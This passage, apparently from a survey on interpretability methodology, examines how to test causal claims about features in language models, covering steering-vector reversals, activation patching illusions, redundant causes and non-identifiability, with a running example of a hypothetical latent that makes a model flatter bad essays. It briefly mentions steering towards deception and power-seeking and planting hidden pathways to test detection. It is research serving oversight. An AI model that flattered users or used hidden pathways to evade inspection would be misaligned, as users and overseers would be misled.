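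Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. When some directions occurred much more often than others, as real features seem to, four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, mostly the most common ones. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the directions, and almost all of them when every direction was equally common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well whether or not it finds the right directions.

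These results don't show that the latents of trained SAEs are meaningless, because the partly random SAEs also learned a good deal. A latent whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature perpendicular to that point. That is far above the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The version with a fixed decoder is a cleaner control because its directions can't move towards features. If its 73,728 directions were spread evenly, even the one nearest to a given feature would have a similarity of only about 0.1 to it.

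The scores are also averages over many latents and tasks, but a debugging claim is about one latent. An SAE could score no better than its random counterpart overall and still contain a latent with a large, specific effect on praise. To test latent 417 against this kind of control, an experimenter would train an SAE with a fixed random decoder on the same layer, pick its best latent for flattery by the original procedure, and ablate that latent on the same essays with an edit of the same size.

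## When the same intervention works on some inputs and not others

Suppose an experimenter steers with latent 417 on 100 bad essays and measures the logit of "excellent" minus the logit of "weak" after the words "This essay is". On 70 essays the difference rises by 1, and on the other 30 it falls by 1. The average effect is

$$\frac{70 \times (+1) + 30 \times (-1)}{100} = +0.4 .$$

A latent that raised the difference by 0.4 on every essay would have the same average. The 95% confidence interval for the mixed case runs from about 0.22 to 0.58, which looks like a clear positive effect. Testing more essays would narrow the interval but would not show that steering makes the model less likely to praise almost a third of them.

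The fall in each of the 30 reversals is a real effect of steering on that essay rather than measurement noise, because a model computes the same logits, apart from tiny rounding differences, every time it runs on the same prompt. Chance affects the result only when the endpoint is a sampled answer. The experimenter then needs several answers per essay, with and without steering, to identify a reversal.

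Reliability is how consistently an intervention's effect has the same sign and a similar size across inputs and settings. Settings include the intervention's strength and the context, such as instructions before the essay. Ablation removes whatever value the latent has, so the size of the change it makes varies with the input. Steering adds the same vector every time, so any variation in its effect comes from the activation it is added to and from the model's later layers.

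### How often steering vectors reverse

Early papers on steering mostly reported averages, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets, mostly of multiple-choice questions about a model's opinions and dispositions, such as power-seeking. For each dataset, they built one steering vector for Llama 2 7B Chat and one for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They recorded the activation when the desired answer followed the question, subtracted the activation when the opposite answer followed, and averaged these differences over the training questions.

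They then added the vector at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, recorded the logit of the desired answer minus that of the other answer, and fitted a straight line to this difference against strength. The slope is the steerability. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the desired answer. On several datasets, almost half of the test questions had negative slopes.

The format of the questions explained part of the variation. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was A and others when it was B, even though Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter marked the desired answer. There was a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". An experimenter who always put the desired answer under the letter a vector favoured would overestimate that vector's reliability.

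Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors with new instructions that told the model to show or avoid the trait. Datasets that were easy to steer with the original prompts usually remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The vectors transferred somewhat less well when the new instructions greatly changed the model's unsteered behaviour, which is a drawback when the aim is to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

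### Predicting which behaviours steer reliably

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asked why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. He reused 36 of the datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, building each vector from 250 pairs of activations and testing it on 500 new questions. He measured unreliability as the share of questions on which steering lowers the logit difference $m$, written $P(\Delta m < 0)$. This share is 0.3 in the essay example. In Braun's experiments, steering lowered $m$ on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

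The best predictors came from the training activations. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ be the difference between the two activations for training question $i$, and let the steering vector $\mathbf{s}$ be the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between them and the vector:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}_i \cdot \mathbf{s}}{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{s}\|} .$$

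If every difference points the same way, the agreement is 1. If 70 of 100 differences of equal length point one way and 30 point the opposite way, it is 0.4. If 250 differences of equal length are all perpendicular to one another, they still have an average, and their agreement with it is $1/\sqrt{250}$, or about 0.06. An experimenter can therefore compute a steering vector even when the examples share no direction.

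Average effects were larger and reversals fewer in datasets with higher agreement, and in datasets where the activations for the two answers were well separated along the steering vector, relative to their spread. Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well on average, and they tended to do well or badly on the same datasets. This suggests that the problem lies in how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training prompts wouldn't solve it.

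Directional agreement is useful for falsifiability because an experimenter can compute it before steering. A dataset with high agreement and many reversals would count against the explanation. But the forecast covers a whole dataset and doesn't identify the questions that will reverse. For a small strength $\lambda$, the effect on question $i$ is about

$$\Delta m_i \approx \lambda\,\mathbf{g}_i \cdot \mathbf{s},$$

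where $\mathbf{g}_i$ is the direction in which a change to the activation raises $m$ fastest. A reversal occurs when $\mathbf{g}_i$ points away from $\mathbf{s}$. Directional agreement measures how the training activations differ, which need not match how the later layers respond to a change.

Bas and Novak (2025) compared a wider range of behaviours in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 targets, from using capital letters to imitating Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour. The table compares steering with telling the same model whom or what to imitate.

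| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Their results are averages, so they don't show how many answers moved the wrong way. They do show that steering is unreliable across strengths, since the behaviour typically became more pronounced and then less so as the strength increased, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. If a claim specifies no strength, its defender can therefore explain away a failed test by saying the steering was either too weak or too strong.

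In the same experiments, the distance between the positive and negative examples didn't predict success (correlation −0.045). This doesn't necessarily contradict Braun, because his measures also account for how much the examples vary, and he measured answer logits, whereas Bas and Novak scored free text. Directional agreement might still predict success in free text, but Braun's evidence comes from multiple-choice questions.

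### Reversals that follow the model's own preference

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, offer an explanation that predicts on which inputs the effect will reverse. They propose that a vector named after correctness or safety may actually track which answer the model already assigns a higher probability. Steering with it would then make that answer even more likely, whether it is right or wrong.

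Let $p(a)$ be the probability of answer $a$ before steering and $p'(a)$ its probability afterwards, and define the gain as $G(a) = \ln\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$. For any two answers $a$ and $b$ with different starting probabilities, Yu and colleagues predict that

$$\ln\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} \times \bigl[G(a) - G(b)\bigr] > 0 .$$

The product is positive when the answer that started ahead gains more. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, and steering changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. The first factor is 0.41 and the second is 0.44, so the prediction holds, but the vector also appears to promote correctness. If the starting probabilities are reversed, the hypothesis predicts that steering will make the right answer even less likely.

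Yu and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B with two sets of questions, BBQ on social bias and SafetyBench on safety. For each dataset, they built one fixed vector by subtracting activations for wrong answers from activations for right ones. Whichever answer the model had initially favoured, right or wrong, gained more from steering.

In the essay example, if the unsteered model already leaned towards "excellent" on exactly the 70 essays with rises, its initial preference explains both the 70 rises and the 30 falls, which might otherwise suggest that the vector is unreliable. The experimenter can test this explanation by recording the model's preference on new essays, predicting the sign of each effect and then steering. An essay on which the less likely word gained more would contradict the prediction. If the prediction keeps succeeding, the label "flattery" is wrong, because the vector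 strengthens the model's initial preference and would make it harsher about essays it already rates poorly.

The evidence is narrower than the hypothesis because it covers one small model and two datasets and compares averages over groups of questions, whereas the formula applies to every pair of answers. Some questions in each group could violate the formula without changing the result, just as an average of +0.4 can include 30 reversals.

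Yu and colleagues also built the vectors only from questions on which the model already favoured the right answer. "Right minus wrong" was therefore also "more likely minus less likely" in every training example, so the vector may have picked up the second contrast. A vector built from a balanced set of questions would be a fairer test of whether the model has a separate direction for correctness. The experiment still shows that a vector's label can describe how a researcher built it without describing what it does.

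Probes provide indirect support. Yu and colleagues trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to identify which one was more likely according to the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, these probes picked the right answer to 78% of new science questions, while ranking the answers by average log-probability per token picked it only 50% of the time.

Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, trace reversals to a small part of the steering vector. They used the second derivatives of a loss that measures the desired behaviour to find the directions in which the model's output responds most sharply to small changes in the vector. The 15 sharpest directions typically accounted for 1–5% of the vector's squared length. With them removed, the vector still had a cosine similarity of more than 0.97 to the original, and it steered generated text better in all 25 conditions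 tested.

Azizi and colleagues attribute the reversals to a response along the sharp directions that varies erratically from input to input. Their measurements only partly fit this explanation. When they steered with the sharp part alone, it pushed between 53% and 100% of inputs the wrong way, depending on the model, task and layer. An erratic effect would produce a rate near 50%, but a rate of 100% means that the sharp part consistently opposes the behaviour. Removing the sharp part also barely changed the measurements on the first generated token, where they had counted the reversals. The better text is good evidence that removing the sharp part improves steering, but weaker evidence that the sharp directions explain why particular inputs reverse.

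### Activations outside their natural range

A steering vector can also produce an activation that no ordinary text would. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions about the model, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. This includes activations that are only a millionth away from a natural one, so the proof doesn't settle the more important question of whether the later layers respond abnormally.

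Patching has the same problem even though it uses only values from real runs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example in which natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. Patching the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ into $(r, 0)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper also reports shifts away from natural activations in three methods used on language models, including SAE reconstruction.

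Grant and colleagues call such a shift harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. They call it pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't use, because the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. If such a pathway responds only above some threshold, it could also make the intervention unreliable, since the same intervention may activate it from some starting activations but not others.

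In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to find out whether researchers could detect such cases. They set each pathway's threshold just above the highest value reached on any test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers didn't change. They intervened to switch the model's choice between "is" and "are", or "he" and "she". They could tell which successful interventions had depended on the planted pathways by turning those pathways off.

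Measuring the distance between a changed activation and the nearest natural ones didn't expose the false successes. On the pronoun task, these successes, which depended on a planted pathway, tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen got better results by holding each neuron in the later layers within its natural range and measuring how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. This test caught 80–94% of the false successes when the pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

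In unmodified models, the same test flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions. This is reassuring about individual neurons, but the test would have missed nearly all cases that involve unusual combinations. The main exception to the low rate was an automated search in Qwen2.5-7B for a direction that would change the verb, excluding the direction already known to work. The test flagged about 30% of that search's successes. Liu and Chen treat the flagged successes as candidates, since nobody knows which pathways are natural in an unmodified model.

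Measuring how far an intervention moves activations is still useful for ruling out crude damage. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions at one token changed the confidence that Gemma 3 expressed, while equally large disturbances at the next token had a markedly different effect. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation. The paper's other argument, that the changed activations stayed within the natural range, is weaker. Their cosine similarity to the originals exceeded 0.99, but 90% of natural pairs had similarities between 0.997 and 1.000, so a similarity of 0.992 would exceed 0.99 and still fall below that range.

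Curved representations may explain why adding the same vector works on some inputs and not others. Suppose the days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle in activation space. The step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Thursday to Friday then point 154 degrees apart (cosine −0.90). Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to a Thursday activation would move it almost directly away from Friday.

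*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along a straight line with steering along a curve fitted to the activations, on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Following the curve gave outputs closer to those of the unsteered model. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that the best steering direction varies across regions of activation space, and in many regions differs substantially from the average direction. If so, a claim about one fixed direction may hold only in the region where most of that direction's training examples lie.

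### When a readout moves and the reader sees nothing

Some interventions move an internal measurement of a concept without making the text noticeably more about that concept. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, found this for mathematical concepts in two DeepSeek models. He built each concept's vector by taking the average activation on texts about it and subtracting the average over all the concepts. After steering, he passed the finished text through the unsteered model and measured how far its average activation extended along the vector, which he called the readout. A second language model judged whether the steered or unsteered text was more about the concept.

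Gangloff first calibrated the judge. Adding one sentence about a concept to an unsteered text, without naming the concept, raised the readout by 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge gave a score of +0.33. Steering raised the readout more, by 0.21, but the judge's score stayed between 0.00 and +0.01. The readout came from the text alone, so steering must have changed the text, but mostly not in ways a reader would recognise as the concept.

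The effect also depended on strength and context. Steering moved the readout in the intended direction only within a narrow range of strengths. Above that range, the text became incoherent. On prompts unrelated to any concept, such as one asking how many seconds are in a week, steering almost never made the smaller model name the concept. On texts about a closely related concept, steering raised the frequency of the steered concept's name from 0.51 to as much as 0.73 per 100 words.

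A claim about what a model writes has to be tested by measuring the text, because measuring a readout can only test claims about the readout itself. If steering with latent 417 raises a flattery readout but teachers can't tell the steered comments from the unsteered ones, the experiment hasn't shown that the latent causes praise.

### Variable causes and the range of a claim

Causes in biology and medicine also vary in their effects. A drug can lower blood pressure in most patients, do nothing for some and raise it in a few, and doctors can still test whether it works. By that standard, researchers need not give up causal claims about a feature because an intervention on it has the opposite effect on some inputs.

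A claim about an average effect is testable even if individual effects vary, but a drug trial can test one only because it specifies the patients, the dose and the outcome in advance. The claim "Latent 417 causes praise" doesn't specify which essays it covers, how strong the steering should be or how praise is measured. If steering fails on 30 of 100 essays, someone defending the claim can say it was about the other 70, and can say the same after any later failure.

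Once the claim specifies which inputs it covers, the same results can support one version of it and refute another. Suppose it covers school essays that two teachers have failed, and the 100 essays are a random sample of these. The results support the claim that steering raises the logit difference by at least 0.2 on average, since the interval for the average begins at 0.22. They refute the claim that steering raises it on at least 90% of such essays, because the 95% interval for the share of essays where the effect reverses runs from about 21% to 39%, above the permitted 10%.

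Interpretability researchers should also be held to a higher standard than medical researchers, and they have little excuse for publishing only the average effect. A medical trial normally gives each patient only one of the treatments, so doctors can't observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other. If a drug makes 70% of patients better and 30% worse, the difference between the groups may look the same as if it helped 40% and had no effect on the rest. An experimenter can run a language model on the same essay with and without steering and see which case applies.

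Medicine also has the advantage that patients with a disease exist as a population independently of the trial, whereas interpretability researchers often write their own test prompts. A reversal rate of 30% on one set of essays is weak evidence of the rate among essays that users submit, unless the researchers sampled from those.

Defenders of a claim may also narrow its range after it fails, for example to essays longer than a page. Doctors do something similar when they find that a drug helps only patients with a certain mutation. The narrower claim needs testing on new inputs, as does an intervention strength or layer chosen after the fact. The model's initial preference is a better basis for narrowing a claim than most properties, because Yu and colleagues explain why it matters and give a formula that predicts the sign of the effect on a new essay.

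## When several features explain the same behaviour equally well

Even when an intervention changes the right behaviour, outperforms its controls and works on every input, several incompatible explanations may still fit the available evidence equally well. Lee and colleagues complain about this underdetermination.

Some kinds of competing explanation are a more serious problem than others. One feature may fit two labels, or two features may have the same effect on the measured outcome. A behaviour may also have two causes, each of which can keep it going when an experimenter removes the other.

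### One neuron with two labels

Lee and colleagues give an example from translation. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and writes "El doctor", with the masculine article. Spanish requires a gender and the English sentence gives none, so the translation is acceptable. But the model may have chosen "el" because it associates doctors with men. If a neuron caused the masculine article, and the model's training texts mentioned no female doctors and no men in other jobs, the labels "doctor" and "male" would describe the neuron equally well on those texts. The neuron would be evidence of bias if "doctor" were the right label, but would be handling ordinary grammar if "male" were.

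Silencing the neuron can't settle the matter, because "el" would disappear under either label. The experimenter needs texts in which the two properties come apart. Lee and colleagues suggest checking whether the neuron is also active when the sentence states the person's gender, as in "the doctor is the man", but that person is both a doctor and male. A female doctor and a male nurse make a better test:

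| Label | Male doctor | Female nurse | Female doctor | Male nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | active | silent | active | silent |
| Male | active | silent | silent | active |
| Doctor or male | active | silent | active | active |
| Doctor and male | active | silent | silent | silent |

All four labels agree on the people in the training texts, but two new sentences are enough to distinguish the labels. No number of additional training texts of the same kind would have done so.

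Joshi and colleagues compare this situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. They apply the same reasoning to the sparse shift autoencoders described earlier, which are mathematically guaranteed to recover concepts that vary separately in the data. If sentiment and topic always change together in the training pairs, the guarantee covers only their mixture.

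### Different directions with the same effect

New inputs are less help when the competing explanations are two directions that do the same thing to the output. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, and the amount of praise in the answer is

$$m = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

The number $h_1$ doesn't affect praise. Suppose also that the length of the answer is $\ell = h_1 - 2h_2$. The table shows the effect of adding each of three directions (not scaled to length one, to keep the arithmetic simple).

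| Direction added | Change in praise | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | +1 | 0 |
| $(1, 0, 1)$ | +1 | +1 |
| $(0, \tfrac{1}{2}, 0)$ | +1 | −1 |

An experimenter who measures only praise can't distinguish the three, although the first and last are perpendicular. Measuring length separates them.

If $\mathbf{g}$ again lists the endpoint's slopes, two directions $\mathbf{d}$ and $\mathbf{d}'$ have the same effect on the endpoint whenever $\mathbf{g}\cdot(\mathbf{d}-\mathbf{d}') = 0$. When activations have three numbers, the directions that raise praise by 1 form a plane. If the change in length is also fixed, only a line of directions remains, and a third independent endpoint reduces that to one direction. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, so the directions with the same effect on a single endpoint form a 2,303-dimensional space.

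This is a linear approximation, which is reliable only for small pushes. If praise were really $2h_2 + h_3 + h_1^2$, with $h_1$ starting at zero, the first two directions would raise it by 0.10 and 0.11 at a strength of 0.1, but by 1 and 2 at a strength of 1. Strong steering can therefore distinguish directions that weak steering can't, although it is more likely to damage the model.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, extend the argument from one endpoint to all of a model's logits. They collect the slopes in a matrix $J$, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Adding any vector $\mathbf{v}_0$ from the null space of $J$, where $J\mathbf{v}_0 = 0$, to a steering vector leaves the logits unchanged to first order.

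The algebra is correct, but it applies only if $J$ has a nonzero null space. A vocabulary usually has many more tokens than an activation has numbers, so $J$ may not have one. $J$ also changes with the prompt, and $\mathbf{v}_0$ would have to lie in the null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on the observation that large networks often respond to far fewer directions than they have. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for directions in one layer of GPT-2 small that have no effect on any later component, and found none. Exact equivalence across all outputs is therefore doubtful, but equivalence on the one or two endpoints in a typical paper is much easier to achieve.

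Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each of five traits, such as formality and politeness, they built a steering vector from 50 pairs of prompts, then made an altered version by adding a random perpendicular vector of length one. Classifiers scored the models' answers to 100 new prompts. The scores with the original and altered vectors differed by an average Cohen's $d$ of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. With 100 answers in each group, chance alone would give about 0.11, so the random addition made no detectable difference. But random directions seldom have much effect on a model, as the experiments with controls showed, and adding an inert component to a steering vector hardly produces a rival explanation.

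Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each trait's vector with a real rival, the direction of greatest variation among the activations, which steered about as well (all differences below 0.27). In the case they consider most striking, sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54. The similar steering results there are more likely a sign that neither vector did much. If the first vector raises sentiment, the part of the second that points the opposite way should lower it. For the second vector to raise it too, the rest of that vector would have to more than make up for this. A direction of greatest variation also has no natural sign, so they should have tested its reverse, which was an equally good candidate.

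### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Patching adds a complication, because the direction then determines both the size of the change and its effect. To patch along one direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length one, the experimenter replaces only that component of the activation $\mathbf{h}$ with its value $\mathbf{h}'\cdot\mathbf{d}$ from another run:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \bigl((\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{h})\cdot\mathbf{d}\bigr)\,\mathbf{d}.$$

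Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a network that copies its input. The input $x$ produces the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is again $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The signal travels through $h_3$, so patching $h_3$ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5.

But patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is also 5. The two runs differ in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output. Patching along the combined direction uses this difference to change $h_2$, which does affect the output but is zero in every unpatched run. The patch therefore works through a dormant pathway that the network never uses on its own. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

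#### The experiment on GPT-2

They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. If a sentence says that Mary and John went to a store and stops just before naming the person John gives the milk to, the model can supply "Mary". Earlier research had traced this ability to a few attention heads. Some heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use that signal to copy the other name. The block of neurons in layer 8 (its MLP) had seemed to contribute almost nothing.

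Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction in that MLP along which patching would make the model treat the names as if their order were reversed. They found another direction in the full activation after layer 8, which the signal has to pass through. They measured how much patching reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, as a percentage of its original value. A reduction of 100% means the two names have equal logits on average.

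| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Full activation after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later steps read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the full activation, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that does not influence the MLP's output, and patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect even after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP has learned.

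#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) include the inventors of the method that Makelov and colleagues used to find the directions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they object that the test for illusions would reject good explanations. In the copying network, the part of the $h_3$ direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along this part moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the way to 5, so even the obviously correct direction would count as illusory.

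That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length one, and after rescaling, the same patch moves the output to 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss entirely, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make the loss larger. Their objection still holds in another form. With only one output, every direction that affects it has the same readable part, so the dormant pathway also passes the rescaled test. Replacing $h_1$ and $h_2$ together does expose the dormant pathway, because the activation becomes $(5, 0, 1)$ and the output stays at 1.

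Wu and colleagues also criticise how the effect was measured. The effect was 46.7%, but the predicted name changed on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They note that a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50% without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that models often combine several components, so three with effects of this size would together reverse the prediction. They also ran an experiment on stored facts, in which they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that this shows only that one can force a particular answer.

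The disagreement about the word "illusion" is harder to resolve. Wu and colleagues see the effect as geometric. Activations naturally vary in ways that later steps ignore, and a direction that follows how activations vary will include some of this ignored variation. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the copying network one can choose new axes that swap the roles of the "real" and "illusory" directions, and that the MLP could contain two genuine signals that cancel out. They think such cancelling signals are unlikely, because the same argument would put them in nearly every MLP between two components that communicate.

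Patching this direction changes the model's preference between the names whichever side is right, so that result can't settle the disagreement. If the model normally gets the order of the names from the layer-8 MLP, patching the whole MLP should push it towards the wrong name, but it didn't. Someone who thinks signals cancelled out can still defend the claim by predicting a kind of sentence on which they don't cancel. The two groups' measurements agree. When Wu and colleagues trained their own directions, patching changed the predicted name about 70% of the time after layer 8 and 4% of the time in the MLP.

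In debugging, a repair may succeed without locating the fault. Makelov and colleagues show that, in many layers, a known method for rewriting facts in a model's weights closely resembles a patch of this kind. That would explain why the method can change a fact in layers that don't appear to store it.

### Causes that cover for each other

A dormant pathway makes an unused direction look like a cause, but redundancy can hide a real cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, borrows an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the bottle would have broken even if one person had not thrown. By the simple test of asking what would have happened otherwise, neither rock broke the bottle. This is a case of overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes, each sufficient without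 the others.

Suppose latents 417 and 902 each take the value 1 on a bad essay, and praise is $\min(1, f_{417} + f_{902})$. Ablating either one alone leaves praise at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0. On an essay where both are 0, setting either one to 1 raises praise to 1.

If ablating latent 417 changes nothing, the latent may still cause praise. But the result does refute the claim that setting 417 to zero lowers praise, including the claim of a 20-point drop, so an engineer who planned to fix the model that way now knows it won't work. Mueller recommends testing in both directions, by ablating a unit where it is active and activating it where it is inactive.

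Another form of redundancy is preemption, in which one cause produces the effect before a backup can. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if hers had missed. Researchers have found attention heads that act as backups, doing little until someone ablates the main head and then taking over. An experimenter can find such a backup by ablating the main cause and searching again. Simultaneous causes are harder to find because no single ablation shows where to look. If 100 latents are active on a token, each has 99 possible partners, which makes 4,950 possible pairs, not counting larger groups.

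"Another latent took over" was one of the excuses that made the original flattery claim unfalsifiable. It becomes testable if the defender names latent 902 and predicts that ablating both latents will lower praise far more than the combined effect of ablating each one alone. If praise doesn't fall that much, the defender has to give up that explanation and can't propose a third latent without testing it.

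How often this happens is uncertain. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although backups were well documented. When several components promote the same output, their effects often add up, so ablating any one of them has a visible effect. An experimenter who gets a null result should consider redundancy as a possible explanation but not assume it.

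#### Chains of causes

A null result can also arise in a causal chain. In Mueller's example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him and ducks. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking saved his life, but his survival didn't depend on the boulder, because he would have survived without it. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive, meaning that if B depends on A and C depends on B, C doesn't necessarily depend on A.

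A model might have a latent that detects insults in a user's message and activates a second latent that keeps the reply calm. Ablating the detector might leave the reply calm, because the model would no longer detect the insult that could have made the reply angry. The detector would still be a cause of the second latent's activity. To test that claim, the experimenter has to measure the second latent's activity instead of the reply's tone.

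Mueller similarly examined a latent in Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists. An earlier analysis had measured effects on the final output and found nothing feeding into this latent. Mueller measured effects on the latent itself and found a sequence of latents feeding into it. Some detect particular numbers, later ones detect lists of numbers, and still later ones detect increasing sequences. An intervention's effect on the output and its effect on a later latent therefore need separate tests.

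### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts these problems in a statistical framework. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to emotions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper distinguishes four failures, which apply to latent 417 as follows:

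- Estimation error: the result would change with a different sample of essays or a different random seed.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly, for instance because no single latent controls praise.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: the researcher measures how well 417 predicts praise and reports that it causes praise.

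Standard statistics deals with estimation error, and comparisons with randomised networks can reveal many mismatches. In one experiment, classifiers trained on each layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Being able to read sentiment from the activations was therefore not evidence that BERT had learned to compute it.

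Non-identifiability is the failure that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers most fundamental. It treats an explanation $e$ as a simplified model that must predict the network's response to a range of questions $q$, some of which involve interventions. Its error is the average distance $D$ between the prediction and the network's actual response:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[D\bigl(\text{network}(q),\, e(q)\bigr)\bigr].$$

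The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. If several tie, the honest result is the whole set of them.

The paper recommends different remedies for two sources of ties between explanations. When many predictive models fit the same data (underspecification), it recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation, for example by preferring simple ones. When several mechanisms are each sufficient to produce the behaviour (overdetermination), it recommends intervening in more ways.

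An example from the paper, adapted here to the flattery latents, shows why the choice of remedy matters. Suppose an anxious tone in the request switches on both 417 and 902, and the model praises the essay if either is active. Three explanations predict every ordinary answer equally well: the model uses only 417, only 902, or both. Preferring the simplest explanation eliminates "both", which is true, and leaves a tie between two false ones. But if a researcher switches on 417 by hand for a user who isn't anxious, the model praises the essay, which rules out the explanation that it uses only 902. Switching on 902 in the same way rules out the explanation that it uses only 417, leaving only the true explanation.

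### What observations, interventions and counterfactuals can establish

The work of Joshi and colleagues fits alongside this framework. They ask which explanations remain indistinguishable after a given kind of evidence, and call such a group an equivalence class. For latent 417, their three kinds of evidence leave different questions open:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
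|---|---|---|
| Observation | One can predict praise from 417 | Whether 417 affects praise, or something earlier affects both |
| Intervention | Changing 417 changes praise on the tested essays | Whether the model normally relies on 417, and whether other latents do the same |
| Counterfactual | This essay would have received no praise with 417 at zero | Whether the same is true of other essays |

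According to Joshi and colleagues, a successful patch doesn't show that a mechanism is unique, so a researcher who claims to have found *the* mechanism must still rule out alternatives within some stated group. They add that steering lets an experimenter control a behaviour without showing that the model contains a variable for the concept.

An experimenter can rerun a language model on the same essay, with the same random draws, and set one latent to zero, so pessimism about testing counterfactuals is excessive in this respect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accordingly treats the network itself as the causal model, with every activation a variable. Counterfactuals stated in ordinary words are harder to test. "Had the model not wanted to flatter the user" doesn't specify which activations to change, and different choices may give different answers.

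Their finding that about half of published claims could be read as too strong relies on annotations by language models, not people. When the main annotator, Claude Opus 4.5, repeated the task through an automated procedure, the figure fell from 53.5% to 41.9%. Seven models agreed only moderately on how strong the claims were.

### Whether better experiments are enough

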